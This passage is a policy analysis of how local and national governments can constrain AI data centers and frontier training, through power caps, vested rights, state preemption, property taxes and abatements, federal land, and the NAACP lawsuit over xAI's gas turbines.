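On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, authorized the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center that Serverfarm was building (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Up to $50 billion was for equipment and improvements, and up to $5 billion was for buying land. The city council had approved the bonds in July, but residents collected enough signatures to force a referendum.

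The vote was about financing, and McCauley points out that it did not directly decide whether Serverfarm could build. Construction had begun earlier in the year, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026). A no vote would have made the project more expensive without removing the buildings, so Clarksville residents who disliked the data center might reasonably have preferred to keep the payments that came with the bonds.

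### What a 25-megawatt cap keeps out

A cap of 25 megawatts allows an ordinary data center but excludes the large campuses that frontier developers prefer. The average data center uses about 5 to 10 megawatts and large ones increasingly need 100 or more, according to Wayne Forward's *Data Centers FAQ* (2026), which the city of Gibraltar, Michigan, has posted for residents. In September 2026 Epoch AI put xAI's Colossus 2, which it ranked the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts, or 38 times the cap. The one-gigawatt Saline campus would be 40 times the cap.

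The National Law Review reports that critics of these thresholds say a data center's power demand is difficult to measure, utilities often use a higher threshold to define a large customer, and the figures rest on outdated averages for data center size. A developer could use these arguments to claim that a cap is arbitrary. But courts usually accept a local government's cutoff if there is a plausible reason for it, and the strain that very large users put on the grid is a plausible reason to limit power use.

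Chips also become more efficient, so a fixed power cap allows more computation each year. If a later generation did twice as much work per watt, a 25-megawatt site would reach 10^26 operations in less than three months, instead of just under six. The cap would still exclude the largest runs, because the computation used in frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year, much faster than chip efficiency.

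An initiative in Mandan, North Dakota, due for a vote on December 15, would make it harder to split a training run among small sites, because it counts the combined power demand of data centers in the city and its surrounding territory. A developer could not place two 20-megawatt buildings side by side. It would need a different town for each site, and each town would have to allow it.

The caps cover any large data center, whatever it does. After the Ohio votes, Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, pointed out that some facilities do not support AI at all (WVXU, *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers*, 2026). A city that wanted only to slow frontier training would therefore also turn away large facilities for ordinary cloud computing. But a general rule on electricity use is probably easier to defend in court than one that singles out AI, and officials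 can check compliance without knowing anything about the models inside.

### Projects that already have vested rights

WVXU expects most Ohio projects that have permits or are under construction to go ahead despite the votes. The main reason is the doctrine of vested rights, which protects owners who have spent heavily in reliance on a valid approval. They would suffer a serious loss if a town could change the rules halfway through construction.

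States differ on when the right begins. In many, the owner must hold a valid permit and have spent substantial money relying on it. Ohio often protects owners earlier because its courts generally apply the zoning rules in force when the owner applied for a building permit. A developer that learns of a coming vote can therefore gain a great deal by filing a complete application before election day.

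Saline Township adopted a one-year moratorium on industrial development in June 2026 while it worked on new zoning rules. The Sun Times News (2026) reported that the township's clerk did not expect the moratorium to affect the OpenAI campus. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, voters chose by almost two to one to approve a measure against a planned $15 billion campus for OpenAI. The measure requires public approval of future tax incentives but did not stop that project, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

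Some officials also exempt existing projects voluntarily. Pulaski County, Arkansas, considered a yearlong moratorium that would have exempted AVAIO Digital Leo, a planned data center that would initially need 150 megawatts and might grow to a gigawatt. One member of the county's governing body supported the exemption because the company had already invested so much there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Arkansas County's Data Center Moratorium Failed Over Vote Miscount* (2026). The moratorium would have allowed the largest project under discussion while blocking smaller ones that had not started. It failed with eight of the ten votes it needed.

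Whether residents can stop a project depends heavily on when they hear of it. Harwood residents learned of the data center about three weeks before construction began. The mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo had signed confidentiality agreements with the developer two months earlier. Nick Phillips, an Applied Digital executive, said the company holds many more public meetings than the law requires. Even so, three weeks is too short to gather signatures, hold an election and change a city charter. A requirement to publish proposals early might give residents more influence than a stricter rule that takes effect too late.

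Residents can sometimes act in time by reversing the rezoning itself. The Wilmington referendums undid zoning changes made nine months earlier on more than 500 acres next to a proposed data center. In Coweta County, Georgia, officials verified 11,065 signatures for a similar referendum, 94 more than the state constitution required. The vote on January 12, 2027, could repeal the rezoning of the 829-acre Project Sail site and ban data centers throughout the county, according to CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*. A lawyer for one of the companies expected litigation. If voters approve the repeal, a court may have to decide whether the companies acquired vested rights in the nine months after the rezoning.

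### How states limit local control

A state legislature can remove a local government's power over data center sites altogether. West Virginia did much of this in 2025 with House Bill 2014, which prevents counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise and similar rules to large data centers that the state has certified. A county there could not, for example, enforce a 25-megawatt cap against a certified project.

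Michigan limits local governments less directly. Townships keep the power to zone, but state rules on exclusionary zoning and site plans apply to every kind of building. These rules protect landowners from arbitrary local decisions, and they can help someone who wants to build apartments in a town that permits only large houses.

The industry wants a statewide framework in Ohio. Tietz said that it could separate out "bad actors" and that he hoped communities would eventually remove their bans. Such a law could leave the new charter amendments in force, override them or set minimum standards. The November results may discourage legislators from overriding the amendments, since legislators face the same voters.

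States can also restrict developers. The campaign group Conserve Ohio, which helped write many of the local measures, is collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment banning large data centers. Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centers. Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas in November 2026, has called for an immediate moratorium there until the state has more thorough rules. A Texas moratorium could affect far more frontier training than all the Ohio caps combined, because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in Texas.

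Developers have also argued for projects by warning that a higher government could step in. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who lobbied for a data center in Chandler, Arizona, told the city to set its own terms before the federal government took away the choice. The planning commission recommended the project 5 to 1, but the council unanimously rejected it, according to Fox Business' *Arizona city unanimously rejects AI data center after residents' outcry*.

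### Whether a refused project goes elsewhere

In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 against annexing the site of a proposed data center known as Project Blue, but the developer continued without the city. Beale Infrastructure had chosen 290 acres outside the city limits, in Pima County, whose supervisors had already agreed to sell and rezone the land. The company had sought annexation so that it could use the city's water. After the vote, it changed the design to use air cooling, which needs far less water, and stayed in the county. In December 2025, Arizona's utility regulators approved its agreement to buy electricity from Tucson Electric Power.

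The council's decision protected Tucson's water supply, which had been a major concern of residents. But it did not stop or move the project, because the county controlled the zoning and the state controlled the power agreement. Tucson also gave up the chance to negotiate an agreement with the developer. Air cooling usually needs more electricity, so the refusal may have replaced a local burden with one shared by a wider area.

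A refusal can also move a project a short distance. When Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, asked the University of Michigan to relocate a planned $1.2 billion data center, the university considered an alternative site next to West Willow, a neighborhood that already had serious environmental problems, according to Planet Detroit. Such a move could be a success for people who wanted to protect one piece of land, but it would not reduce the total amount of computing power.

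Counts of blocked projects can easily exaggerate how much construction is lost. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the security company 10a Labs, used public information such as news reports to estimate that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion by March 2025. These figures are now old, and they measure announced investment, which often includes buildings that the developer might never have finished. A delayed project may open a few months late, and a company blocked in one town may build the same data center in the next county. No public count seems to track blocked projects to their next site, so nobody can say with much confidence how many moved, shrank or were abandoned.

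A developer that can buy hundreds of spare acres is unlikely to depend on a single township's consent. Besides its site in Saline Township, Related Digital owned 476 acres in neighboring Bridgewater Township, which it promised in writing not to develop. If Saline Township had held out, the company might have tried to build in Bridgewater instead, though that site might have lacked suitable transmission lines and Bridgewater might also have refused.

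### When many refusals reduce the total supply

Refusals can lower the total supply of computing power if developers run out of acceptable sites. Suppose developers want to open 10 gigawatts of capacity in a year and suitable sites could support 15. If local governments refuse 4 gigawatts, developers can still build all 10, though they may have to pay more for land or accept a worse location. If local governments refuse 7, developers can build only 8 until someone finds new sites or supplies more power. The same refusal by one county can therefore reduce the total considerably in one year and not at all in another.

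Land itself is plentiful, and developers need only a few willing places, so widespread opposition does not necessarily leave them without a site. Ten townships with campuses like Saline's could together host 10 gigawatts. By mid-November, voters had used 46 ballot measures to limit data centers, covering at most about one in 800 of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. Councils have imposed many other limits without a ballot, including moratoria in Denver and Minneapolis, but most local governments have done nothing.

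Suitable power is much scarcer. Most of those 39,000 places lack high-voltage lines with a gigawatt to spare, and a developer cannot quickly add that capacity elsewhere because new grid connections take a long time. Refusals would matter most if they covered the sites that already have spare capacity. A developer could respond by generating its own electricity, usually with gas, but it would need turbines and a state air permit, and its neighbors would have another reason to object.

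Polls suggest that more refusals are likely. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 72 percent of voters would oppose a new data center in their community. But developers can consider local attitudes when they choose a site. Phillips said that Applied Digital picked Harwood partly for its "pro-business landscape", along with its cool climate and access to energy. A company can look for towns where opposition is weaker, negotiate quietly and withdraw if the first meetings go badly.

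Developers could also offer future hosts several times what Related Digital agreed to pay Saline Township in the settlement without changing a project's economics much. One percent of the Saline campus's cost would be about $430 million, thirty times the settlement payment. After the November elections, the industry group Infrastructure for America published a "Good Actor Pledge" in which its members promise to pay for their own power, limit their water use and invest in local communities. If even a small share of places with good power connections accept these offers, the total supply of data centers may hardly fall.

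Widespread refusals would also take time to affect frontier training. Ohio alone had more than 200 data center projects planned or under construction, and those with vested rights would still open. The largest sites take up to two years to build, so limits adopted in late 2026 might have little effect on available computing power before 2028. Meanwhile, approved sites would probably gain value.

Local refusals would favor companies that secured their sites early. OpenAI already has campuses in operation or under construction in several states, while a new laboratory would have to rent from an existing owner or find a town willing to accept a data center. Refusals could concentrate frontier development among fewer companies, even if they slowed its overall growth.

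## How much influence do local taxes and tax breaks give?

Local governments can tax laboratories and data centers within their borders, and some now depend on the money. At current rates, these taxes are too small to stop anyone from training a frontier model, but they might determine which of two similar sites a developer chooses. A town could also attach conditions about AI to a tax break, although no known agreement includes them.

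### San Francisco's taxes on a laboratory

San Francisco taxes a company's gross receipts, the money it takes in before subtracting any costs, so a laboratory that makes a loss still owes tax. The rate depends on the kind of business. An AI laboratory would almost certainly fall into the category for information companies and most scientific research. The San Francisco Treasurer's *Gross Receipts Tax* and San Francisco Treasurer's *Prop M 2024 Business Tax Reform* give these rates for 2026:

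| Tax | Rate | Receipts it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Gross receipts tax | 1.000 to 1.680 percent | San Francisco receipts |
| Homelessness tax | 0.574 to 0.820 percent | San Francisco receipts above $25 million |
| Overpaid executive tax | 0.020 to 0.120 percent | San Francisco receipts of large companies whose highest-paid manager earns over 100 times the median San Francisco employee |

The top gross receipts tax rate will reach 1.858 percent in 2028. The city taxes biotechnology research at lower rates than other research, so it could presumably set a separate rate for AI research, though California cities need voters' approval to raise a tax.

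Most of a laboratory's customers are outside San Francisco, so the city uses a formula to decide how much of the laboratory's receipts to count as local. If R is the company's total receipts, L is its receipts from customers in the city, and p is the share of its payroll there, the receipts attributed to the city are 0.75 × L + 0.25 × p × R. The San Francisco Treasurer gives the example of an information company with total receipts of $30 billion, $30 million of receipts from customers in the city, and 20 percent of its payroll there. It would owe about $36.9 million a year, or 0.12 percent of its total receipts. With 40 percent of its payroll in the city, which is more realistic for a laboratory with its headquarters there, it would owe about $74 million, or 0.25 percent.

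Nearly all of that bill comes from the payroll part of the formula. If the company had 5,000 equally paid employees, each one in San Francisco would add about $37,500 a year to its tax, which it could save by moving a researcher to Mountain View. That is probably small compared with a frontier researcher's pay, but it gives the company some reason to put new staff outside the city. The sales part doesn't affect this choice, because the company owes that tax wherever its staff work.

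### The vote on executive pay

In June 2026, San Francisco voters decided on two changes to the executive tax. Labor unions put one of them, Proposition D, on the ballot to help close a $600 million city deficit. It would have raised the top rate from 0.120 to 1.121 percent and compared executives' pay with the median for all of a company's employees, including those outside San Francisco, where wages are usually lower. The city's chief economist, Ted Egan, estimated the effect on a technology company with $30 billion of receipts and 40 percent of its payroll in the city. The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Raising the Overpaid Executive Gross Receipts Tax / Reducing Business Taxes* (2026) reports that the company's executive tax would have risen from $1.8 million to $28.1 million a year, and its total bill for the three taxes by about a third.

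Egan predicted that the measure would reduce the number of jobs in the city by an average of 944 over twenty years. 48 Hills (2026), a local news site that criticized the coverage of his report, pointed out that about 484,000 people work in San Francisco, so the predicted loss is about 0.2 percent. Egan also warned that large companies might leave faster than his model assumed. Among information companies that filed city taxes in 2018, 2021, 2024 and 2025, the average share of payroll in San Francisco fell from 44 to 11 percent. But most of the fall came by 2021, after the pandemic had made remote work common. The sample also excludes companies too new to have filed in 2018, such as Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

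Mayor Daniel Lurie and the Chamber of Commerce argued that San Francisco's "Overpaid CEO" tax would drive businesses away. *San Francisco's 'Overpaid CEO' tax measure fails* (Gilman, 2026) reports that opponents spent $5.8 million and supporters $2.7 million, and that voters rejected the measure by about 54 to 46 percent. Sergey Brin gave $500,000 to a committee opposing it, according to Fox Business' *San Francisco voters reject tax hike targeting companies with highly paid executives*. Voters also rejected Proposition C, the chamber's competing measure, which would have exempted more small businesses and allowed one last small increase in the executive tax. CBS News' *San Francisco voters to decide on dueling measures* lists an officer of Advance SF, a business group whose members include OpenAI, among Proposition C's backers.

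The result fits Peterson's view that cities avoid policies that might drive employers away. But the vote took place during an AI boom. By August, the San Francisco Controller's Office's *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2026) described accelerating growth, with asking rents up 14 percent since March. A threat to leave can evidently influence voters even while AI companies are leasing more of the city's offices.

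California gains much more than San Francisco when an AI laboratory's staff become rich, because the state taxes personal income and its cities are not allowed to. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic IPO delivers US$1 billion income tax boost to California* (2026), Anthropic's stock market debut brought $1 billion in income tax to California and $60 million to New York City, which has its own income tax. Stock pay at California technology companies accounted for 13 percent of the state's income tax withholding in 2026, up from about 5 percent in 2021. The state therefore has more to lose than San Francisco if AI companies' share prices fall.

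### The tax on a gigawatt data center

A data center's owner usually pays property tax on the land and buildings. In Virginia and many other states, the owner of the computers inside also pays a yearly tax on them. The county sets a rate per $100 of assessed value, and the assessed value of computers falls quickly as they age.

Loudoun County, Virginia, just west of Washington, D.C., has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers. Its rates for 2026 are $0.805 per $100 on land and buildings and $4.15 per $100 on data center equipment, Blue Ridge Leader reports. Epoch AI's figures for its hypothetical network imply that a one-gigawatt site costs about $24 billion, of which $15 billion is for servers. Suppose that Loudoun valued the land and buildings at their $9 billion cost, and the servers at half their price in the first year and ten percentage points less each year after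 that. If the owner replaced nothing, it would owe:

| Year | Tax on land and buildings | Tax on servers | Total | Share of the $24 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $72 million | $311 million | $384 million | 1.6 percent |
| 2 | $72 million | $249 million | $321 million | 1.3 percent |
| 3 | $72 million | $187 million | $259 million | 1.1 percent |
| 4 | $72 million | $125 million | $197 million | 0.8 percent |
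| 5 | $72 million | $62 million | $135 million | 0.6 percent |

The total over five years is about $1.3 billion, or 5.4 percent of the cost.

Supervisors in neighboring Prince William County more than doubled the tax on data center equipment, from $1.80 per $100 in 2022 to $3.70, as Potomac Local reported. They then raised it to $4.15, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025). On the example site, the full increase from $1.80 to $4.15 would add about $530 million over five years, or 2.2 percent of the cost.

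Delay is expensive too. If the $15 billion of servers are useful for five years, each month they stand idle wastes about $250 million. A developer could therefore accept the whole Prince William increase, about half a billion dollars, if its site there would open a little over two months sooner than the alternative. A change in the tax rate could plausibly determine which of two counties a developer chooses if both can supply power equally quickly, but it is unlikely to send a developer to a county where the grid connection would take a year longer.

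State taxes can matter as much as local ones. A 6 percent sales tax on the example's servers would be $900 million, nearly as much as five years of Loudoun's tax on them. Virginia exempts data center equipment from its sales tax, which cost the state about $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*. Because the state gives up this revenue while counties still collect their own taxes, a county has less reason than the state to question whether the industry pays enough in taxes.

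### Loudoun County's dependence

Data centers provide 45 percent of Loudoun's local tax revenue and 69 percent of its growth in the county's budget for the year that began in July 2026, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). For the year before, the county administrator, Tim Hemstreet, put their share at 38 percent of general fund revenue, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show a seven-point rise in one year.

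Loudoun County has used its data center revenue to spend more and tax residents less. The new budget adds 234 staff positions and cuts the tax on cars, saving the owner of a $30,000 vehicle about $352. The county also plans to borrow less by using $347 million more in taxes to pay for roads, schools and other projects over six years than it had planned earlier. If data center revenue fell by a fifth, Loudoun would lose 9 percent of its local taxes and would have to cut services or raise taxes on residents who are used to falling rates.

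Loudoun's revenue also depends on companies buying new chips. In the example above, the tax on the servers drops by 80 percent between the first and fifth years unless the owner replaces them. A rule that led companies to buy fewer chips would therefore cost the county money even if every data center stayed open. Slowing frontier AI would probably reduce chip purchases, though companies would still buy some to serve their customers.

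This dependence has not stopped Loudoun from restricting the industry. In March 2025 its board of supervisors began requiring its approval for each new data center in certain districts where developers could previously build without it. The Loudoun Coalition wants the county to go further by keeping its dependence from growing and using the "excess" revenue to borrow less. But a county can limit new data centers much more easily than it can give up revenue from existing ones.

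Local governments can start to depend on data center revenue before a data center opens. Louisa County, also in Virginia, cut its personal property tax rate while its data centers were still under construction because it was already receiving revenue from the projects, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*.

### The tax break in Abilene, Texas

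Abilene, a mid-sized city in west-central Texas, has OpenAI's flagship Stargate campus, where the company probably trained GPT-6 Astra. Lancium, an energy company, owns the land and leased part of it to Crusoe, which builds data centers there for Oracle. OpenAI trains and runs its models on Oracle's computers. According to the Texas Economic Development Council (2025), Lancium brought its land inside the city limits under a partnership with Abilene's development corporation that began in 2021. The city and Taylor County then agreed to their first tax abatements in over a decade. In a tax abatement, a local government temporarily reduces property tax in return for investment.

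Abilene agreed to cut the project's property tax by 85 percent. The main conditions are that Crusoe and Lancium invest at least $2.4 billion and create 357 full-time jobs that pay at least $57,600 a year, according to Best of AI's *Crusoe's Project Stargate data center tax break in Abilene, Texas* (2025), which summarizes a Business Insider report. Advisor Perspectives (2025) adds that the companies had to finish construction by August 2026 and that the discount lasts two decades. A single Texas abatement normally lasts ten years at most, so the longer period may combine several agreements or phases.

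The journalist Christopher Collins told Texas Standard that Stargate chose Abilene for its open land, its energy and its tax agreement. His account doesn't establish whether the project would have come without the tax break. At Loudoun's rates, an 85 percent discount on the example site would save its owner about $1.1 billion over five years, enough to make up for more than four months of delay. Abatements of this size could well determine which site a developer chooses when two Texas sites have similar land and power.

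Other Texas counties have made similar offers. Guadalupe County approved about $500 million in tax relief for a $14.5 billion campus that would create 480 jobs, according to The Real Deal's *CloudBurst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026). That is roughly $1 million per job, which makes employment a poor justification for the deal. The deal makes more sense if the county expects to collect more from the remaining taxes than it would otherwise have collected from the land.

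### What developers promise in return

Developers also make contractual promises that have little to do with tax rates. In a community benefits agreement, a developer promises payments or protections in return for local support. A development agreement usually covers permits and construction, and can bind the local government as well, for example by fixing which rules will apply. Saline Township obtained its money for fire services and farmland in a lawsuit settlement. Dickens County, Texas, which has fewer than 2,000 people, gave Galaxy Digital a $20.5 million tax abatement and obtained $2 million for local housing, according to The Texas Spur's *$20.5M tax abatement paves way for Galaxy growth in Dickens County*.

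No known agreement of either kind, and no known tax abatement, limits what a developer may train or requires it to train safely. The published conditions cover investment, jobs, wages, housing, noise, water, power, land and emergency services. Some contracts are confidential, so an exception may exist.

A town could still ask for such a condition, because a company that wants a tax break can agree to more than the town could impose through zoning. Texas's abatement law already requires agreements to let local officials inspect the property, although the purpose is to check that the company has built what it promised. A town could ask for an outside auditor to certify each year that any frontier developer using the site had followed its own published safety policy.

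Abilene would have found this awkward because its agreements are with Lancium and Crusoe, not with OpenAI, which trains the models. Crusoe would have had to put the condition in its lease to Oracle, and Oracle in its contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI then broke its promise, the city could probably do no more than end the discount, and Crusoe or Oracle would bear the loss first.

The value of the tax break also limits what a town can ask for. An 85 percent discount on the example site would be worth about $220 million a year on average. That is much more than an annual safety audit would cost, but less than the developer would lose by leaving the servers idle for a month. A town could therefore use a tax break to get a developer to accept some outside scrutiny of its frontier AI, but probably not to pause training.

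### Bargaining power or dependence

Prince William County's supervisors repeatedly raised the equipment tax while the data center industry was growing there, once by a vote of 7 to 1. This is fairly good evidence that a county with something developers need can charge more for it. A developer cannot move a half-built data center, which strengthens the county's position unless a contract fixes the tax in advance. The county's advantage weakens over time because the owner can install its next generation of chips in another county.

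But Prince William used its position to raise money, and it would face different incentives if it wanted to slow AI development. Higher taxes give a county more to spend as long as the industry keeps growing. A limit on training would reduce that revenue, and residents would notice the loss in their tax bills or their schools.

Taxation seems to help local governments bargain over money, water and noise, but to make them less willing to restrain development itself. That reluctance depends partly on how they use the revenue. A county that spends it on salaries and permanent tax cuts needs it again every year, whereas one that pays off debt could give up some of it much more easily.

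## When can a national government take computing power out of local hands?

A county that refuses to rezone farmland for a data center cannot stop the federal government from allowing one on a military base nearby. In Britain, ministers can approve a data center on private land after the local council has refused it. The U.S. Justice Department has cited national security in trying to end a lawsuit over an xAI data center's power supply, so far without success. But governments have used these powers at only a few sites, and private companies own most of the computing power that trains frontier models.

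### Why county zoning does not bind the federal government

The U.S. Constitution gives Congress control of federal property and makes federal law supreme over state and local law. Courts have ruled that a city or county cannot regulate the federal government unless Congress allows it. Even if a county zones a field for agriculture, the federal government can build a data center there if it owns the land. It can also buy more land, or take it and compensate the owner, if Congress has authorized the purpose.

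The law is less clear when a private company builds on federal land for its own profit. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Co.* (1987), a company mined limestone in a national forest near Big Sur. The U.S. Forest Service had approved the mine, but California's coastal commission wanted the company to get a state permit as well. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the commission could require one. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor distinguished land-use planning, which chooses what land is for, from environmental regulation, which limits the damage however people use the land. She assumed that federal law rules out state planning on federal land, but found that it left room for environmental permits. The company had sued before the commission set any conditions, so the justices did not decide how strict those could be.

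By this reasoning, a 25-megawatt cap like those in Ohio would probably not apply to a private data center on federal land, because a cap controls what may be built there. A limit on generator emissions probably would, though a judge might well treat it as a ban if a state set it so low that no data center could meet it. No court is known to have applied *Granite Rock* to an AI data center, so these are only reasonable guesses.

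Air pollution is a clearer case because Congress has legislated on it. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require federal installations to get state air permits. The next year Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make federal facilities follow state and local air rules. A gas plant on federal land therefore generally needs the same air permit as one on private land. However, states gave up legal authority over some older military bases long ago, and many of their other laws do not apply there.

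Local governments may also be able to tax the companies. In *United States v. City of Detroit* (1958), the manufacturer Borg-Warner leased part of a federally owned plant. When a business used tax-exempt property for profit, Michigan law taxed the business as if it owned the property. The Supreme Court upheld the tax because the company was billed, not the federal government. But a state cannot single out federal tenants for worse treatment. In 2022 the justices unanimously struck down a Washington State workers' compensation law that applied only to people working for federal contractors at the Hanford nuclear site.

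### Data centers planned on federal land

In April 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy named 16 of its sites where companies might build AI data centers. It later chose four to take forward, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. That October, the Air Force invited proposals for land on five bases, including Edwards in California. Three projects on Energy Department land have since become fairly concrete. Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* describes the Ohio and Kentucky projects, and the MeriTalk article covers the one in South Carolina.

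| Site | Planned size | Companies | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 gigawatts | SoftBank, American Electric Power | Launched in March 2026; the power company is planning the route of new transmission lines |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 gigawatts | Brookfield, NextEra Energy | Announced in July 2026; completion due in 2031 or 2032 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 gigawatt | Amentum | The company won the right to negotiate a lease in July 2026 |

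These three total 12.8 gigawatts, enough to power 47 simultaneous training runs, each the size of GPT-6 Astra's (an estimated 270 megawatts). None is known to have opened.

The Paducah plant enriched uranium until 2013. The project's partners say it still has transmission capacity, water, fiber and roads, so the federal government can offer grid infrastructure that is scarce elsewhere. The partners plan 2 gigawatts of gas generation and 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) predicts 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

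Kentucky officials will still have some say. State utility regulators must approve the power supply agreement, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). A new residents' group, Protect McCracken County, has raised questions about the project. But residents cannot ask the county to refuse a rezoning, as people in Saline Township did, because the project doesn't need one. Their better options are the state's hearings on power and pollution.

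The Ohio project shows another limit of federal ownership. American Electric Power plans to build high-voltage lines to the site, which will have to cross land that the Energy Department does not own. The company is preparing to consult landowners and communities about the route. Counties have little control over these lines either, because a state board approves them in Ohio, but the board could delay or change the project.

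Building on federal land is also a slow way to avoid local opposition. The Paducah site will take at least five years to build, while the largest private sites take under two, so a laboratory that wants more chips in 2028 would do better to find a county willing to host them.

Putting a data center on federal land does not give the government much control over what happens inside it. Brookfield will operate the Paducah campus, and in July it was still discussing who would use the space. As landlord, the Energy Department could write conditions on frontier training into a lease, much as a town could attach them to a tax break. No such condition is known.

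### The gas turbines near Memphis

xAI brought in gas turbines to power its Memphis data centers because it did not want to wait for enough electricity from the grid. Memphis' chamber of commerce announced the first data center, Colossus 1, by surprise in June 2024. The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* reports that xAI began running turbines there without applying for a permit, relying on an exemption for the first 364 days. In 2025 it asked the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, to approve 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that disputed the exemption, counted as many as 35 on the site.

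In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI. The company later removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The local permit process and the threat of a lawsuit seem to have reduced the number of turbines, but only after the turbines had helped xAI open its data center quickly.

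Shelby County had no authority over the turbines for the second data center, Colossus 2. The data center is in Memphis, but xAI put the turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that the turbines needed no air permit because they would stay on trailers and were therefore "mobile" and "temporary". In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalized a rule clarifying that temporary turbines are still subject to pollution controls (Insurance Journal, *Why the Trump Administration Is Defending Musk’s xAI Data Centers in Court*, 2026), but Mississippi did not change its position.

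The NAACP filed a citizen suit on April 14, 2026, under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens sue polluters. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the complaint counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, nearly twice the power that GPT-6 Astra's training run needed. The NAACP estimated that the turbines could emit 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, and its lawyers raised that figure to more than 5,000 tons as xAI added turbines.

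The NAACP asked for penalties of $124,426 per day of violation and an order to shut the turbines down until xAI had permits. A year of penalties would total about $45 million, which is little compared with the $20 billion that xAI has said it will invest in Southaven. A shutdown order would be far more serious. In May the NAACP asked the judge to stop the turbines while the case continued, but the number of turbines kept growing. Gizmodo reported 57 by mid-May, and Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reported 69 in October.

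### The Justice Department's attempt to end the lawsuit

On June 15, 2026, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Its filing, *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), includes a statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of AI. He called the continued operation of Grok, xAI's model, "a matter of paramount national security". He wrote that Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran, and warned that a shortage of power or computing capacity would harm many of the military's tools. Mississippi Free Press reported that Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also submitted a statement in favor of dismissal.

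The department did not ask the judge to weigh national security against air pollution, however. It claimed a right to end the suit whatever its reasons, by the following argument:

1. The Clean Air Act allows the federal government to join any citizen suit.
2. Federal court rules allow a plaintiff to withdraw a case before the defendant has filed an answer.
3. The Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, and the penalties in a citizen suit go to the federal treasury.
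4. The government may therefore join as a plaintiff and withdraw the whole case, even if the citizens who brought it object.

The fourth step is much harder to accept than the first two. A plaintiff can normally withdraw its own claims, but the department wanted to withdraw the NAACP's. The Clean Air Act already lets the government block a citizen suit, but only if it brings its own case against the polluter and pursues it diligently. *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, from Harvard's environmental law program (EELP), observes that the department hardly explained how a government that chose not to enforce the law could have the same power. It also says the government had never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the case should be dismissed.

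On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress meant to allow people to sue even when federal and state officials choose not to enforce the act. She did not consider the national security concerns "relevant", according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. This was reasonable, since the department had told her that its reasons should not affect the result. So she did not decide how much weight a court should give national security when choosing whether to shut down a data center's power supply. That question could return when she considers the request to stop the turbines.

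On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She found that turbines on trailers were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan. According to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*, she accepted that the state had told xAI it needed no permit, but did not think a court had to follow the state's interpretation.

Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law, and at the end of October she had not ruled on the request to stop the turbines. On November 30 the government asked her for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). Two San Antonio data center developers now also argue that citizen suits are unconstitutional (Mehta, 2026, *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits*).

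xAI may not need to win. It says it will remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 and is building a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant, for which Mississippi issued a permit in March 2026. State officials have allowed some of the temporary turbines to run for five extra months because the permanent ones are late. The lawsuit may have encouraged xAI to replace the turbines, but there is no sign that it has interrupted any training.

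Mississippi has so far done more than the federal government to protect xAI's power supply, because it decided that the turbines needed no permit. An appeals court could still change that. If it rules that the federal government can dismiss citizen suits at will, the ruling would also hurt local governments directly, because the Clean Air Act allows cities to bring these suits too. Memphis would lose a way to challenge pollution from Southaven, where it has no permit power.

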